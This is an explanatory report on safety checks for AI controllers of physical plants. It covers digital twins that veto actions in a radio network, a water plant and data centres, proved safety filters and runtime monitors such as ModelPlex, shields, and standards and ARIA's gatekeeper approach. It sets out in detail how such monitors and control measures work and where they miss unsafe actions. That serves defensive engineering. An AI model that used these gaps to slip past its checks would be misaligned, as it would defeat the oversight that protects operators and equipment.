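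But the proof depends on assumptions about timing. Clavière and colleagues, for example, assume that the controller runs at exactly regular intervals (one second in their aircraft example) and always finishes before the next interval begins. Engineers call irregular timing *jitter*, and a proof no longer applies if the jitter exceeds what the proof allows.

The repaired policy for the server room is proven safe forever, provided it acts once a minute. In a room at 25.0 °C with 60 kW of cooling, it lowers cooling to 40 kW, and the room peaks at exactly 27 °C. If the next decision comes a minute late, cooling stays at 40 kW for two minutes, and the readings can be 25.8, 26.6, 27.2, 27.6 and 27.8 °C. To allow for one late decision in each recovery, the policy could cut cooling from 60 kW to 40 kW only at or below 24.2 °C.

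Repeating the proof for a different control interval may not work either. With one action per second, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could prove that their taxiing aircraft stays on the runway for 90 per cent of the states. The share fell to 76 per cent with ten actions per second, and to zero with 100 because errors accumulated. With a new method for a controller that acts continuously, the share was 84 per cent. However, this method replaces the network with simpler formulas, and for about 80 per cent of the cells, verification tools could neither confirm nor refute that the formulas cover the network's behaviour. Most of these attempts reached the 12-hour time limit.

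Real control rates also fluctuate slightly, a problem ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave to future work. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) covers a range of intervals between actions, but it proves only that the plant is stable, meaning that it settles down. Engineers would still have to show that the plant stays within its limits while it settles. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) aims to prove safety despite delays.

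Runtime checks make timing assumptions too, because a planned recovery works only if its commands arrive on time. But the filter can compare time stamps in every cycle and start the recovery as soon as it detects a delay. A timer can protect a proved controller in the same way, as long as it triggers the recovery while the plant is still recoverable.

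## Digital twins tested as action checks in a radio network, a water plant and a data centre

Few published tests of a twin-based check report how often the check is wrong. The most thorough is in *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a twin that checks each proposed change to a mobile network and reports how often the twin wrongly approves or refuses a change. The controller in such a network has at most a second to decide. Studies of a water-treatment plant, data centres, factories and a chemical plant measure less, but they cover slower systems that are more like the server room.

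### Fitting a twin to a mobile network

In an open radio access network, an operator combines base stations and control software from several suppliers. Outside companies write small control programs called *xApps*, which run on a shared controller and act at intervals of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The developers usually have no access to the network their program will control, so nobody can check the whole system beforehand.

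The xApp in these tests saves energy by moving phones to neighbouring cells with a better signal and putting a cell to sleep when its last phone has left. A sleeping site draws about 450 watts, compared with 780 when idle. But this can overload the remaining cells or leave their signals too weak. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues therefore count a state as safe only if no cell's load exceeds 50 per cent and the signal stays above a minimum quality.

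They keep the twin in step with the network in three ways:

- **Fitting.** A learned program takes the network's measurements and infers the settings, such as bandwidth and packet size, with which a simulator would reproduce them. The simulator then tries variations of these settings, and the software keeps the best match.
- **Calibration.** Two filters compare the simulator's output with each new measurement and correct the difference. One suits gradual changes and the other sudden ones, and the software gives more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate.
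- **Resynchronisation.** A detector accumulates evidence that the remaining errors have grown, much like the scores that Trakas and colleagues use for safety margins. When the evidence crosses a threshold, the software infers the settings afresh and restarts the simulator.

Calibration made the largest difference. Across seven network sizes, from 4 to 16 cells, it cut the median error from 14.4–34.9 per cent to 2.7–6.5 per cent. The remaining error is about the same as the difference between two runs of the same simulator with different random numbers.

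The detector is designed for continuous use, whereas an ordinary statistical test is designed to be used once. Software that repeated an ordinary test after every measurement had a 51 per cent chance of raising a false alarm within 5,000 measurements. The new detector, set to the same nominal limit of 5 per cent, had a 2.3 per cent chance. In a separate test with a stricter limit, it took an average of 2.5 measurements to detect a large shift and 69 to detect a small one. At one reading a minute, as in the server room, detecting a small shift would take over an hour on average.

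A twin that matches the measurements can still have the wrong settings. The search over settings reduced the mismatch from 18.9 to 10.3 per cent, but it moved only about four of the eleven numerical settings towards their true values and moved the others away. Some settings can't be inferred from ordinary operation because, like the server room's failed compressor, they have no effect until the system needs its full capacity. The size of a data buffer in the network is one example. Zhang, Hossen and colleagues therefore rely on a running record of how well the twin has predicted the results of actions, rather than on the settings being right.

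### Deciding in microseconds

Simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones takes about 123 seconds, so the simulator is too slow to check individual actions. It runs only when the twin needs resynchronising.

A much simpler *forward model* predicts what each action will do. If a cell has no traffic, the model predicts that putting it to sleep changes nothing. Otherwise, it moves the cell's traffic to the least-loaded neighbour, increases the amount because phones with weaker signals need more capacity, and lowers their signal quality by a fixed amount. The check then works as follows:

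1. The forward model predicts the measurements after the action.
2. The software draws a range around the prediction. Its width, the *radius*, depends on recent errors.
3. If every outcome in the range is safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the network stays as it is.
4. The software compares the real outcome with the prediction and adjusts the radius.

A decision takes about 7.5 microseconds. The adjustment in step 4 is adaptive conformal prediction, which Huriot and colleagues also use in their filter:

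new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the real outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, α is an error budget that the operator chooses, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The radius never falls below zero.

Suppose the server room used this check with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 °C. Every miss would widen the range by 0.09 °C, and every correct prediction would narrow it by 0.01 °C. One miss would therefore widen the range as much as nine correct predictions narrow it, which keeps the share of misses near one in ten.

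The method would need two changes for the server room. It checks only the state right after an action, which is reasonable for a network because the operator can wake a sleeping cell. In the server room, the check would have to count only recoverable states as safe, and refusing an action would have to trigger the backup controller instead of leaving the cooling as it is.

### What the error budget permits

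The guarantee holds because the check approves an action only if the whole range is safe. If an approved action has an unsafe outcome, that outcome must lie outside the range. Every false approval is therefore a miss, so a limit on misses also limits false approvals.

Misses can't continue indefinitely, because each one widens the range. If prediction errors never exceed some largest value B, the range eventually becomes wide enough to contain every outcome. After T decisions, the share of misses is at most

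α + (B + γ) / (γ × T)

This holds however the plant drifts and however crude the forward model is. A poor model makes the range wide and causes false refusals.

With B = 2 °C, the server room's limit would be 0.1 + 21 / T, so the check could miss at most 165 times over a day of 1,440 decisions. In the worst case, all 165 misses would be approvals of unsafe actions, and as many as 23 could come in a row if the radius had previously shrunk to zero. An offline proof or a worst-case safety filter would allow no unsafe actions, provided its model was right. An error budget suits a phone network much better than a server room, because a bad decision in a phone network means a few seconds of poor service.

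The limit is also a share of all decisions, including refusals. If the check approved 100 of 1,000 proposed actions and all 100 were unsafe, the false-approval rate would be 10 per cent, which is still within a budget of 0.1.

Certifying a very small budget takes a lot of data. The method sets the starting radius from recorded segments, and with 39 segments the smallest budget it can certify is 1 in 40, or 0.025. A budget of 1 in 10,000 would require 9,999 segments.

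### False approvals and false refusals in the radio network

In most of the tests, a second run of the simulator stood in for the real network. With a budget of 0.10, the range should contain 90 per cent of outcomes. The range contained 84.3 per cent when the network's behaviour drifted and 85.2 per cent when traffic came in bursts. These runs had only 27 to 35 decisions, during which the radius could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points, but the new errors required 3.5 to 9.6. This shortfall is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee's second term is still large after so few decisions. A short dangerous period can therefore end before the check adapts.

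Most misses did no harm, because at every budget the check had refused the action in at least 70 per cent of them. In longer runs with a budget of 0.05, false approvals made up 0.16 per cent of decisions in the worst drift scenario. An xApp whose actions all went ahead broke the limits in 11 per cent of decisions under drift and 35 per cent without drift.

But the check also refused many safe actions. In 210 runs with drift, Zhang, Hossen and colleagues compared it with an oracle, a program with access to the true outcome of every action. Even with a loose budget of 0.30, the check approved only 47 per cent of the safe actions and captured 40 per cent of the energy saving that the oracle could achieve. Of the actions it approved, 92.3 per cent were safe. It did distinguish between a safe controller and a deliberately unsafe one, approving 26.5 per cent of the first controller's proposals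 and 1.9 per cent of the second's.

The researchers then replaced the simulated network with working base-station software from a different project, which shares no code with the twin. Only the radio link was still simulated. In steady conditions, the twin's average errors for four measured quantities were between 0.2 and 4.9 per cent. After changes in traffic, the averages rose to between 10 and 20 per cent, partly because one idle cell produced huge percentage errors. There were no false approvals, and the predicted ranges contained 85 per cent of outcomes.

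A final test used real radio hardware with an adjustable device that weakens the signal. The connection had to carry at least 30 megabits per second. The check approved signal reductions of up to 30 decibels and rejected reductions of 35 and 40. The researchers then bypassed the check and tried both rejected settings. The speed fell below the minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35, so the rejection at 35 was mistaken.

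The same experiments exposed a fault that no twin could have predicted. In one widely used base-station program, every control routine reported success without changing anything. If the check had relied on these reports, it would have recorded results for actions that never took place and used them to adjust its radius. The researchers therefore confirmed that each action had taken effect by looking at the component that allocates radio capacity.

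### A twin that vetoes network changes at a water plant

An attacker who breaks into a factory's computer network usually starts by finding out which address belongs to which machine. One defence is to keep changing the addresses, but a change at the wrong moment can delay a command to a pump or valve. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin to veto address changes that could disturb the plant. The twin checks these changes, not commands to the equipment, but the veto still depends on a forecast of tank levels and water acidity.

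The plant is SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The twin is a neural network trained on five days of SWaT's operating records, and it forecasts the next ten seconds. The experiments used a separate simulator in place of the real plant. The simulator was based on equations for the equipment and shared no parameters with the twin, so the twin was not tested against a copy of itself.

A forecast passes only if it stays inside the limits by two margins combined. The first is the twin's 99th-percentile error, meaning that 99 per cent of its errors on fresh data were no larger than this. The second is a fixed guard band for disturbance from the change itself. These margins are 7.6 and 20 per cent, respectively, of the distance from the centre of the permitted range to its edge. For a tank whose level must stay between 500 and 800 millimetres, the forecast must stay between about 541 and 759.

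A second test checks the *mass balance* of a tank without using the twin's forecasts. The volume in the tank should change by the inflow minus the outflow, and the software raises an alarm if the balance is off by more than 0.35 cubic metres an hour while the twin and the sensors agree. That combination suggests that somebody has manipulated both the sensor data and the twin's training data. With this and a related test in place, attacks that corrupted a tenth of the training data got an unsafe change approved in 12.1 per cent of trials, down from 78.5 per cent.

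Like the server room's twin, the mass balance can't detect a sensor with a constant error. It can also miss worn equipment, because a 10 per cent loss in a pump that moves 1.8 cubic metres an hour is only 0.18 cubic metres an hour, well below the alarm threshold.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds to decide on and install a change, a tenth of the interval at which the plant's controllers read their inputs. They measured the complete process only on a workstation, where it took 21.9 milliseconds on average and, by their cautious estimate, no more than 37.1 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases. On smaller computers, they timed only the twin and the choice of change. A Raspberry Pi took 105 milliseconds to run a full batch of 32 forecasts, but they estimate that the three forecasts needed for a single decision would take about 18 milliseconds.

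### No violation in 50 runs

The researchers ran the system 50 times for half an hour each, and the plant never left its limits. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)^50. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

So the true rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent of runs. At that rate, nearly three of the 48 half-hours in a day would contain a violation. Getting the bound below 1 per cent would take 299 clean runs.

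The closest competing method, which has no twin, had violations in 5 of 50 runs. The difference from BALLAST's zero is suggestive but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Removing the veto from BALLAST led to eight violations, which is better evidence that the veto matters.

It is less clear that the forecast matters. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a network change disturbs communication for tens of milliseconds, while tank levels take minutes to respond. Refusing changes whenever the plant is far from its normal state might work just as well, but they have not tested this. They infer from the training results that the system refused about 10 per cent of proposed changes, but they did not measure how many of these would have been harmless.

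They also tested an outdated twin by changing its parameters but not those of the simulated plant. With an error of 5 per cent in the efficiency of one pump, the margins still prevented any violations in 50 runs. An error of 10 per cent led to one violation, and errors in several parts at once led to five.

None of these results comes from plant hardware. Other researchers had earlier measured commercial network switches and found that some confirm a change up to 400 milliseconds before it takes effect, and occasionally much earlier. A decision within 50 milliseconds would be of little use on such equipment.

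### Testing controllers in a data centre's twin

DCVerse, the data-centre platform from the first section, is the closest published match to the server room. Its twin combines equations for chillers, pumps and fans with a fast learned approximation, and its engineers calibrated the twin against records from a real data centre. The twin's average errors ranged from 0.5 per cent for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9 per cent for the power of the water pumps.

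These figures are little help in setting a safety margin, because they are averages and a margin has to cover the largest errors. The published comparison also covers only six quantities, which don't include the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, where the service limits apply.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues describe a system in which the twin simulates what several trained controllers propose for each action. The software moves any unsafe proposal to the nearest safe value and then selects the best proposal. An engineer can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious controller. The engineer has time to do this because control intervals last several minutes, but reviewing every action around the clock would take a lot of staff. Human review may make operators more willing to use such a system. In an industry survey that the study cites, the share of respondents who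 trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024.

The published results are for whole controllers. The researchers trained many controllers in the twin, discarded those that wasted energy or broke limits there, and compared the rest with a standard set of rules. A controller that set only the air temperature and fan speeds saved 3.08 per cent of the power, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09 per cent. The second used colder water, which increased the chillers' energy use but reduced that of the pumps and fans by more. Both stayed within the temperature and humidity limits throughout.

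These results come from the same twin in which the controllers were trained, so the saving and the full compliance are only predictions for the real data centre. The study does not report how often the check wrongly approved or refused individual actions.

An AI system has controlled real data centres for much longer. DeepMind (2018) announced that its software was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres, under the supervision of their operators. Every five minutes, the cloud-based software collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then verified each action before carrying it out.

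### Factories and a chemical plant

The longest published record of a twin in industrial use comes from Liveline Technologies, whose software has run in car-parts factories since 2023. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* on more than 200 pairs of models across ten production lines. Each pair is a learned twin for one product and an AI controller trained in that twin.

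Before they go into use, new twins and controllers must perform well on recorded production runs that were not part of their training, and 78 per cent of retrained models pass. During operation, each action gets only a simple check. If the AI controller proposes a setting outside a permitted range, stops working or is overruled by an operator, a conventional controller running alongside it takes over. This resembles a simplex architecture, although the study does not prove that the conventional controller can always recover.

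On average, the twins predicted the direction of a change correctly 78 per cent of the time. That can be accurate enough to rank controllers over a long production run, but it would be a weak basis for approving a single risky action.

Gu and colleagues report steadier production than with conventional control and no safety incidents caused by the AI controllers. The figures come from the company's own records, and nobody outside the company has audited them. In a six-month trial of only 15 controllers at one factory, operators also overrode 23 per cent of those that had passed every technical test. The company's scoring therefore normally penalises controllers that depart from the operators' usual settings. This makes overrides less likely, but it also penalises a controller whose unusual settings would run the line better.

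In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant that makes acetone and had language models choose the operators' response to faults, such as a failed pump. Without any response, the plant shut down in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. Much depended on how the models' proposals were checked. The methods compared included simulation in a twin, fixed rules about evidence and authority, and a second language model acting as a judge.

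With the weakest of the four language models, 13 scenarios ended in a shutdown when nothing checked its actions. Checking them against fixed rules reduced this to 7, but the language-model judge raised it to 15. A bad check can therefore be worse than no check, presumably because it blocks useful actions as well as harmful ones. In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, no single action the researchers evaluated would have prevented a shutdown, so no check could have helped.

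The twin in these experiments was an exact copy of the simulated plant. Vyas and Mercangöz chose this to compare the checks under equal conditions, but the results therefore do not show how a twin with errors would perform. The plant also had eleven independent protective functions that the language models could not bypass.

### The cases side by side

| | OpenTwin | BALLAST | DCVerse | Car-parts factories |
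|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between actions | 10 ms to 1 s | 2 to 10 min | Minutes | Not given |
| Twin error | Median 2.7–6.5% | 99th percentile 3.8% of the permitted range | Average 0.5–2.9% | Direction right 78% of the time |
| Time to decide | 7.5 µs | 21.9 ms on average | Not given | Not given |
| False approvals | 0.16% of decisions, with a budget of 5% | No violation in 50 runs | Not measured | No incidents reported |
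| False refusals | 53% of safe actions, with a budget of 30% | About 10% of changes refused, harmless ones included | Not measured | Not measured |

The error figures can't be ranked because each study measured something different. Only BALLAST reports a high-percentile error, the most useful kind of figure for setting a margin.

The only measured rates of false refusal come from the fastest plants, although the slowest have the most time to simulate every action in detail. One reason is that measuring these rates requires knowing what a refused action would have done. This is easy to find out in a simulator, but on real equipment somebody has to carry out the refused action. The radio researchers did this with two settings that could at worst slow down a test connection, but few operators would try it with a reactor or a room full of servers.

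A safer way to collect such data is to run the check in *shadow mode*, where it assesses the existing controller's actions but can't block them. Engineers can count a false refusal whenever the check would have refused an action that turned out well. False approvals are much harder to count, because a trusted controller rarely does anything unsafe. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose two weeks of observation for a new plant, followed by two weeks of cautious operation with a doubled guard band. To pass, the system would have to make 5,000 network changes without a violation. By the same calculation as for the 50 runs, this would put the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.06 per cent per change, though only for conditions like those of the two weeks.

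## Combining a proof with runtime checks, and how standards treat them

Tests of a digital twin measure how often its checks go wrong, but even 50 runs without an error don't rule out rare failures. When one false approval could hurt people, engineers also want a proof that the safety filter is correct.

### Proving the filter instead of the AI controller

A proof that the filter works can treat the AI controller as unknown. For the server room, the few lines of arithmetic in the first section are enough, and they stay valid however often engineers retrain the controller.

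The proof is harder for larger plants. Because the AI controller may propose anything, the proof must cover states that a sensible controller would never enter. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, warn that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller, depending on the number of quantities and the model's uncertainty.

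Even a proved filter depends on other things working. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh estimates of the plant's state with justified error bounds, corrections that the plant can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. In the server room, engineers would have to trust four parts:

| Trusted part | How it could fail | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's code | It rounds 27.04 °C down to 27.0 °C | A proof that extends to the machine code |
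| The model | The room warms 25 per cent faster than modelled | A monitor that compares readings with the model |
| The sensors | The thermometer reads 0.5 °C too low | An independent thermometer |
| The backup | A failed compressor limits cooling to 80 kW | Regular tests at full cooling |

### ModelPlex: deriving the checks from a proof

A proof about a model makes a plant safe only if the plant behaves like the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, remarks that nobody makes a car safer by proving a model of a bouncing ball and renaming the file "car". ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer developed, uses the proof to derive formulas that a computer can check during operation:

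1. Engineers write a model in which controller decisions alternate with physical motion, and use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every run of the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex takes one round of this loop and writes down the condition under which the model could have moved from one measured state to the next.
3. The prover simplifies the condition until only arithmetic on the measurements remains, and proves each simplification correct.
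4. Before each action, a *controller monitor* checks whether the model permits the AI controller's choice. After the next reading, a *model monitor* checks whether the plant has behaved as the model allows.
5. If either check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

For the server room, the controller monitor would require that cooling changes by at most 20 kW and that the action passes the safety test from the first section. The model monitor would require

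−0.01 × cooling ≤ change in temperature ≤ 0.01 × (120 − cooling)

At 25.0 °C, for example, the controller monitor accepts a drop from 60 to 40 kW, and a minute later the model monitor accepts any reading from 24.6 to 25.8 °C. A room that warms 25 per cent faster than modelled can reach 26.0 °C, which raises an alarm.

A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no danger. Platzer's example is a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball might hit the ground at 4 metres per second and leave it at 3, which would set off the alarm. The ball still stays below its starting height, but this proof doesn't cover it.

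### What the theorems preserve

The central theorem about ModelPlex is that the system is safe if the monitoring formula holds for the current measurements and control choice. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adds two theorems about what a fallback can achieve when the formula does not hold. Both theorems use the invariant set from the original safety proof.

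If the controller monitor rejects an action, the fallback can replace it before it affects the plant. The plant then stays in the invariant set, as long as it was already there and follows the model.

The model monitor raises an alarm only after the plant has moved. The theorem for this case shows only that the plant would have stayed in the invariant set if the fallback had acted when the violation began and the plant had then followed the model. In the fast-warming room, the alarm comes too late for recovery, so the proof still needs a margin for model error.

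Mitsch and Platzer also extend the method to inexact sensors and actuators. Their monitors work with ranges around the measured values and the chosen actions, since the true values may lie anywhere within those ranges.

### Carrying the proof down to machine code

ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, but computers work with limited precision. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the proved model into machine code that checks an unproven controller's actions and replaces unsafe ones. A chain of proofs in several theorem provers connects this code to the original model, so engineers don't have to trust a programmer's translation of the formulas.

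In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the whole chain to a simulated car that follows arcs and straight lines from one waypoint to the next. They proved that the car stays near its path and keeps to the speed limits whenever it is close to a waypoint. They also proved that suitable accelerations can always bring a moving car to the waypoint ahead of it, so the safety rules never force it to get stuck.

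The safety proof took 279 interactions from a person and the proof that the vehicle reaches the waypoint took 589, while software carried out about 280,000 steps. The proofs rerun automatically in 23 and 73 seconds, respectively. The proofs use symbols for braking power, delay and tolerance, so engineers can reuse them for other vehicles of the same type by filling in different numbers.

The researchers then tested the monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator with more complicated physics than their model, and allowed a tolerance of 1 metre. The table shows how often each monitor failed with their most compliant steering controller, and how often the model monitor failed with amateur human drivers.

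| Course | Average speed, automatic | Controller monitor failed | Model monitor failed | Model monitor failed, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

No run violated the safety requirements. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. This is true of the two slower courses, but on the fast course the guarantees applied at most 34 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the car relied on emergency braking without the full guarantee. A better model or a larger tolerance would make the guarantees apply more often. The guarantees also assume perfect sensing and safely chosen waypoints.

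### Proving where a check is unnecessary

A filter that runs at every step may use a lot of computing time on actions that are obviously safe. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that analyses the AI controller offline to find the inputs for which it always acts safely, and switches off the filter, or shield, for those inputs. A fast sampling method first divides the inputs into regions that look safe or unsafe. An exact verification tool then confirms or rejects the regions that look safe. Finally, the software merges the unsafe regions, which numbered about 60,000 in one task, into fewer, larger ones that it can look up quickly.

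For example, the faulty server-room policy from the section on offline proofs fails the safety test in 46 states, all between 22.9 and 25.1 °C with at most 60 kW of cooling. That range also contains 34 states where the policy passes, so a shield covering the whole range would run in 80 of the 567 recoverable states.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 controllers for each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five. In the first task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but the verification tool found unsafe inputs for all of them. A shield that ran at every step prevented collisions but multiplied computing time by 31 to 40. With the offline analysis, the shield ran in only 29 to 45 per cent of steps and multiplied computing time by 13 to 22. The exact verification took about two hours per controller on a computing cluster.

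In the second task, the shield ran in 1 to 3 per cent of steps for three controllers, but in more than half for the other two. The researchers skipped exact verification in this task, so the regions without a shield had only a statistical guarantee.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends the idea to robots controlled by large language and vision models, which are far too big for verification tools. In its system, FEARL, the large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network combines these numbers with simple safety measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action. The offline analysis covers only the small network, but it accounts for every list of numbers the large model could send, including ones based on a hallucination.

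| Simulated task | Share of inputs certified | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

No runs with the shield had safety violations, compared with up to 2.7 per cent of runs without it. A large certified share doesn't guarantee that the shield will have little effect, because the effect depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it does there. For the ready-made model, replacing about one action in a hundred reduced the success rate by 12 percentage points.

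In 18 runs on a real indoor robot, the shielded system had no collisions, while 27.8 per cent of runs without the shield ended in one. Both versions reached the goal in 61.1 per cent of runs. After 18 runs without a collision, the shielded system's true collision rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, by the same calculation as for the water plant.

FEARL's certificate is statistical and allows up to 0.5 per cent of the certified region to be unsafe, even though the shield is off there. It also covers only single decisions, such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close. Checking decisions one at a time may be enough for an indoor robot that moves about 6 centimetres per step, but not for a server room, where the effects of one action last several minutes.

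### Preparing in advance or computing during operation

Engineers can also prepare everything in advance, recompute the safe set while the plant runs, or do something in between. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a drone controller prepared entirely in advance. Its learned policy can only choose among feedback laws that share one safety certificate, and it can switch between them at any time without leaving the certified set. Like the controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair with ReachECO, the policy needs no filter as long as the model is right.

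*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines a proof with a small runtime check. Software derives a simple program from the neural network and proves the program safe by finding an invariant set. During operation, a model of the system predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is outside the set, the simple program chooses the action instead.

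A filter can also use a stored set of safe states to correct an action. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains a neural network offline to approximate which states are safe over 12 seconds in different conditions. During operation, the filter tests a batch of possible inputs and applies the passing input closest to the one the driver or controller proposed. If none passes, a recovery policy takes over. Choosing from a batch is quick, but the network only approximates the safe set, so its error must be bounded before the result counts as a proof.

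Schoellig and colleagues note that predictive safety filters shift effort from computing sets offline to solving an optimisation problem online. That makes them easier to update. If a worn valve lets the server room's cooling rise by only 10 kW a minute, a drop to 40 kW is safe only up to 23.4 °C instead of 25.0 °C. A stored table of safe temperatures would need recalculating, but the online check needs only the new rate.

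*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) recomputes the invariant sets themselves. In its example, a car turning left across oncoming traffic needs new sets whenever the other cars change speed. Computing the two sets took 77 and 62 milliseconds on average. However, the car's controller doesn't treat the sets as hard limits, so there is no guarantee. A guarantee would require either a hard limit or a backup that keeps the car inside the set, and the study leaves this to future work.

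Weekly and Bayen propose guarding learned robot controllers with their rapidly recomputed sets. They have not yet compared these with a stored set on the same robot under changing disturbances, so it is unclear how much safety the extra computing adds.

### How standards count the risk

Functional-safety standards cover the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. They don't demand zero risk, but engineers have to show that they have reduced it to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product of four factors:

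risk = R × P(event) × P(no control) × P(harm)

R is how often hazardous behaviour occurs. P(event) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, P(no control) is the probability that the system cannot control that event, and P(harm) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

Suppose an AI controller proposes a dangerous cut in the server room's cooling 100 times a year. The servers then become busy in 10 per cent of these cases, the room overheats in half of those, and one in five overheatings destroys equipment. The expected number of destructive events is 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 a year.

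A safety filter mainly reduces the third factor, P(no control). If it cuts this probability from 0.5 to 0.005, the risk falls to one event in 100 years. Hess and colleagues say the factor could reach zero only if engineers knew and measured the disturbances, states and possible inputs perfectly. In the server room, if a hidden compressor fault made the backup useless in one case in 20, P(no control) could not fall below 0.05, and equipment would still fail about once in ten years.

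The filter's proof is only part of the evidence that the standards require. Engineers must also identify the hazards, specify the conditions in which the system may operate, derive safety requirements from them, and document their checks and tests throughout development. For the server room, the operating conditions would include the heat limit of 120 kW. If the servers gave off 130 kW, the proof would no longer apply. Standards for automated vehicles require the system to detect when it is leaving its permitted conditions and to move to a safe state.

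IEC 61508, the most general functional-safety standard, recommends formal methods, particularly where the required reliability is high. For road vehicles with AI, ISO/PAS 8800 requires logic that keeps the AI within predefined limits, which may include a backup without AI. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing because one proof can cover a whole class of situations, but nobody has yet measured the reduction against established procedures.

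ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report that offers guidance on supervising AI systems, and its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft revised in 2021, describes how a monitor and backup can bound the behaviour of a complex function, much as in a simplex architecture.

From January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation, a binding law adopted in 2023, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed filter around a learned controller would probably fall outside that category, so engineers have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learning out of the filter.

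### Guaranteed Safe AI and the gatekeeper

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In the server room, the world model is the temperature equation with its bounds on heat and cooling, and the specification is the 27 °C limit.

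The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach. In the original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to open-source tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, with work on physical systems planned as the tools mature. Possible applications include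 industrial process control and water works.

The new thesis treats runtime monitoring as *defence in depth*, an extra layer of protection. Software compares incoming observations with the mathematical model and alerts people to anomalies that may affect safety. Ammann also describes automated systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Engineers certify the combined behaviour of all three. The second arrangement suits a server room better, because a person may not respond to an alert within the two or three minutes available.

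### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model. Supporters can reply that the framework guarantees safety only relative to a world model, and that monitoring can reveal when the model is wrong. This is a good reply for a cooling plant, which engineers can describe with a few equations and measure every minute. It is much weaker for an AI system that acts freely in society, because an accurate model may not exist and monitoring may reveal errors too late.

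Specifications can also be incomplete. The FEARL researchers point out that their safety measurements can't express a rule such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table. Hess and colleagues argue that nobody can list every relevant situation in an open environment. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that help people write and audit them, but it doesn't claim the problem is solved.

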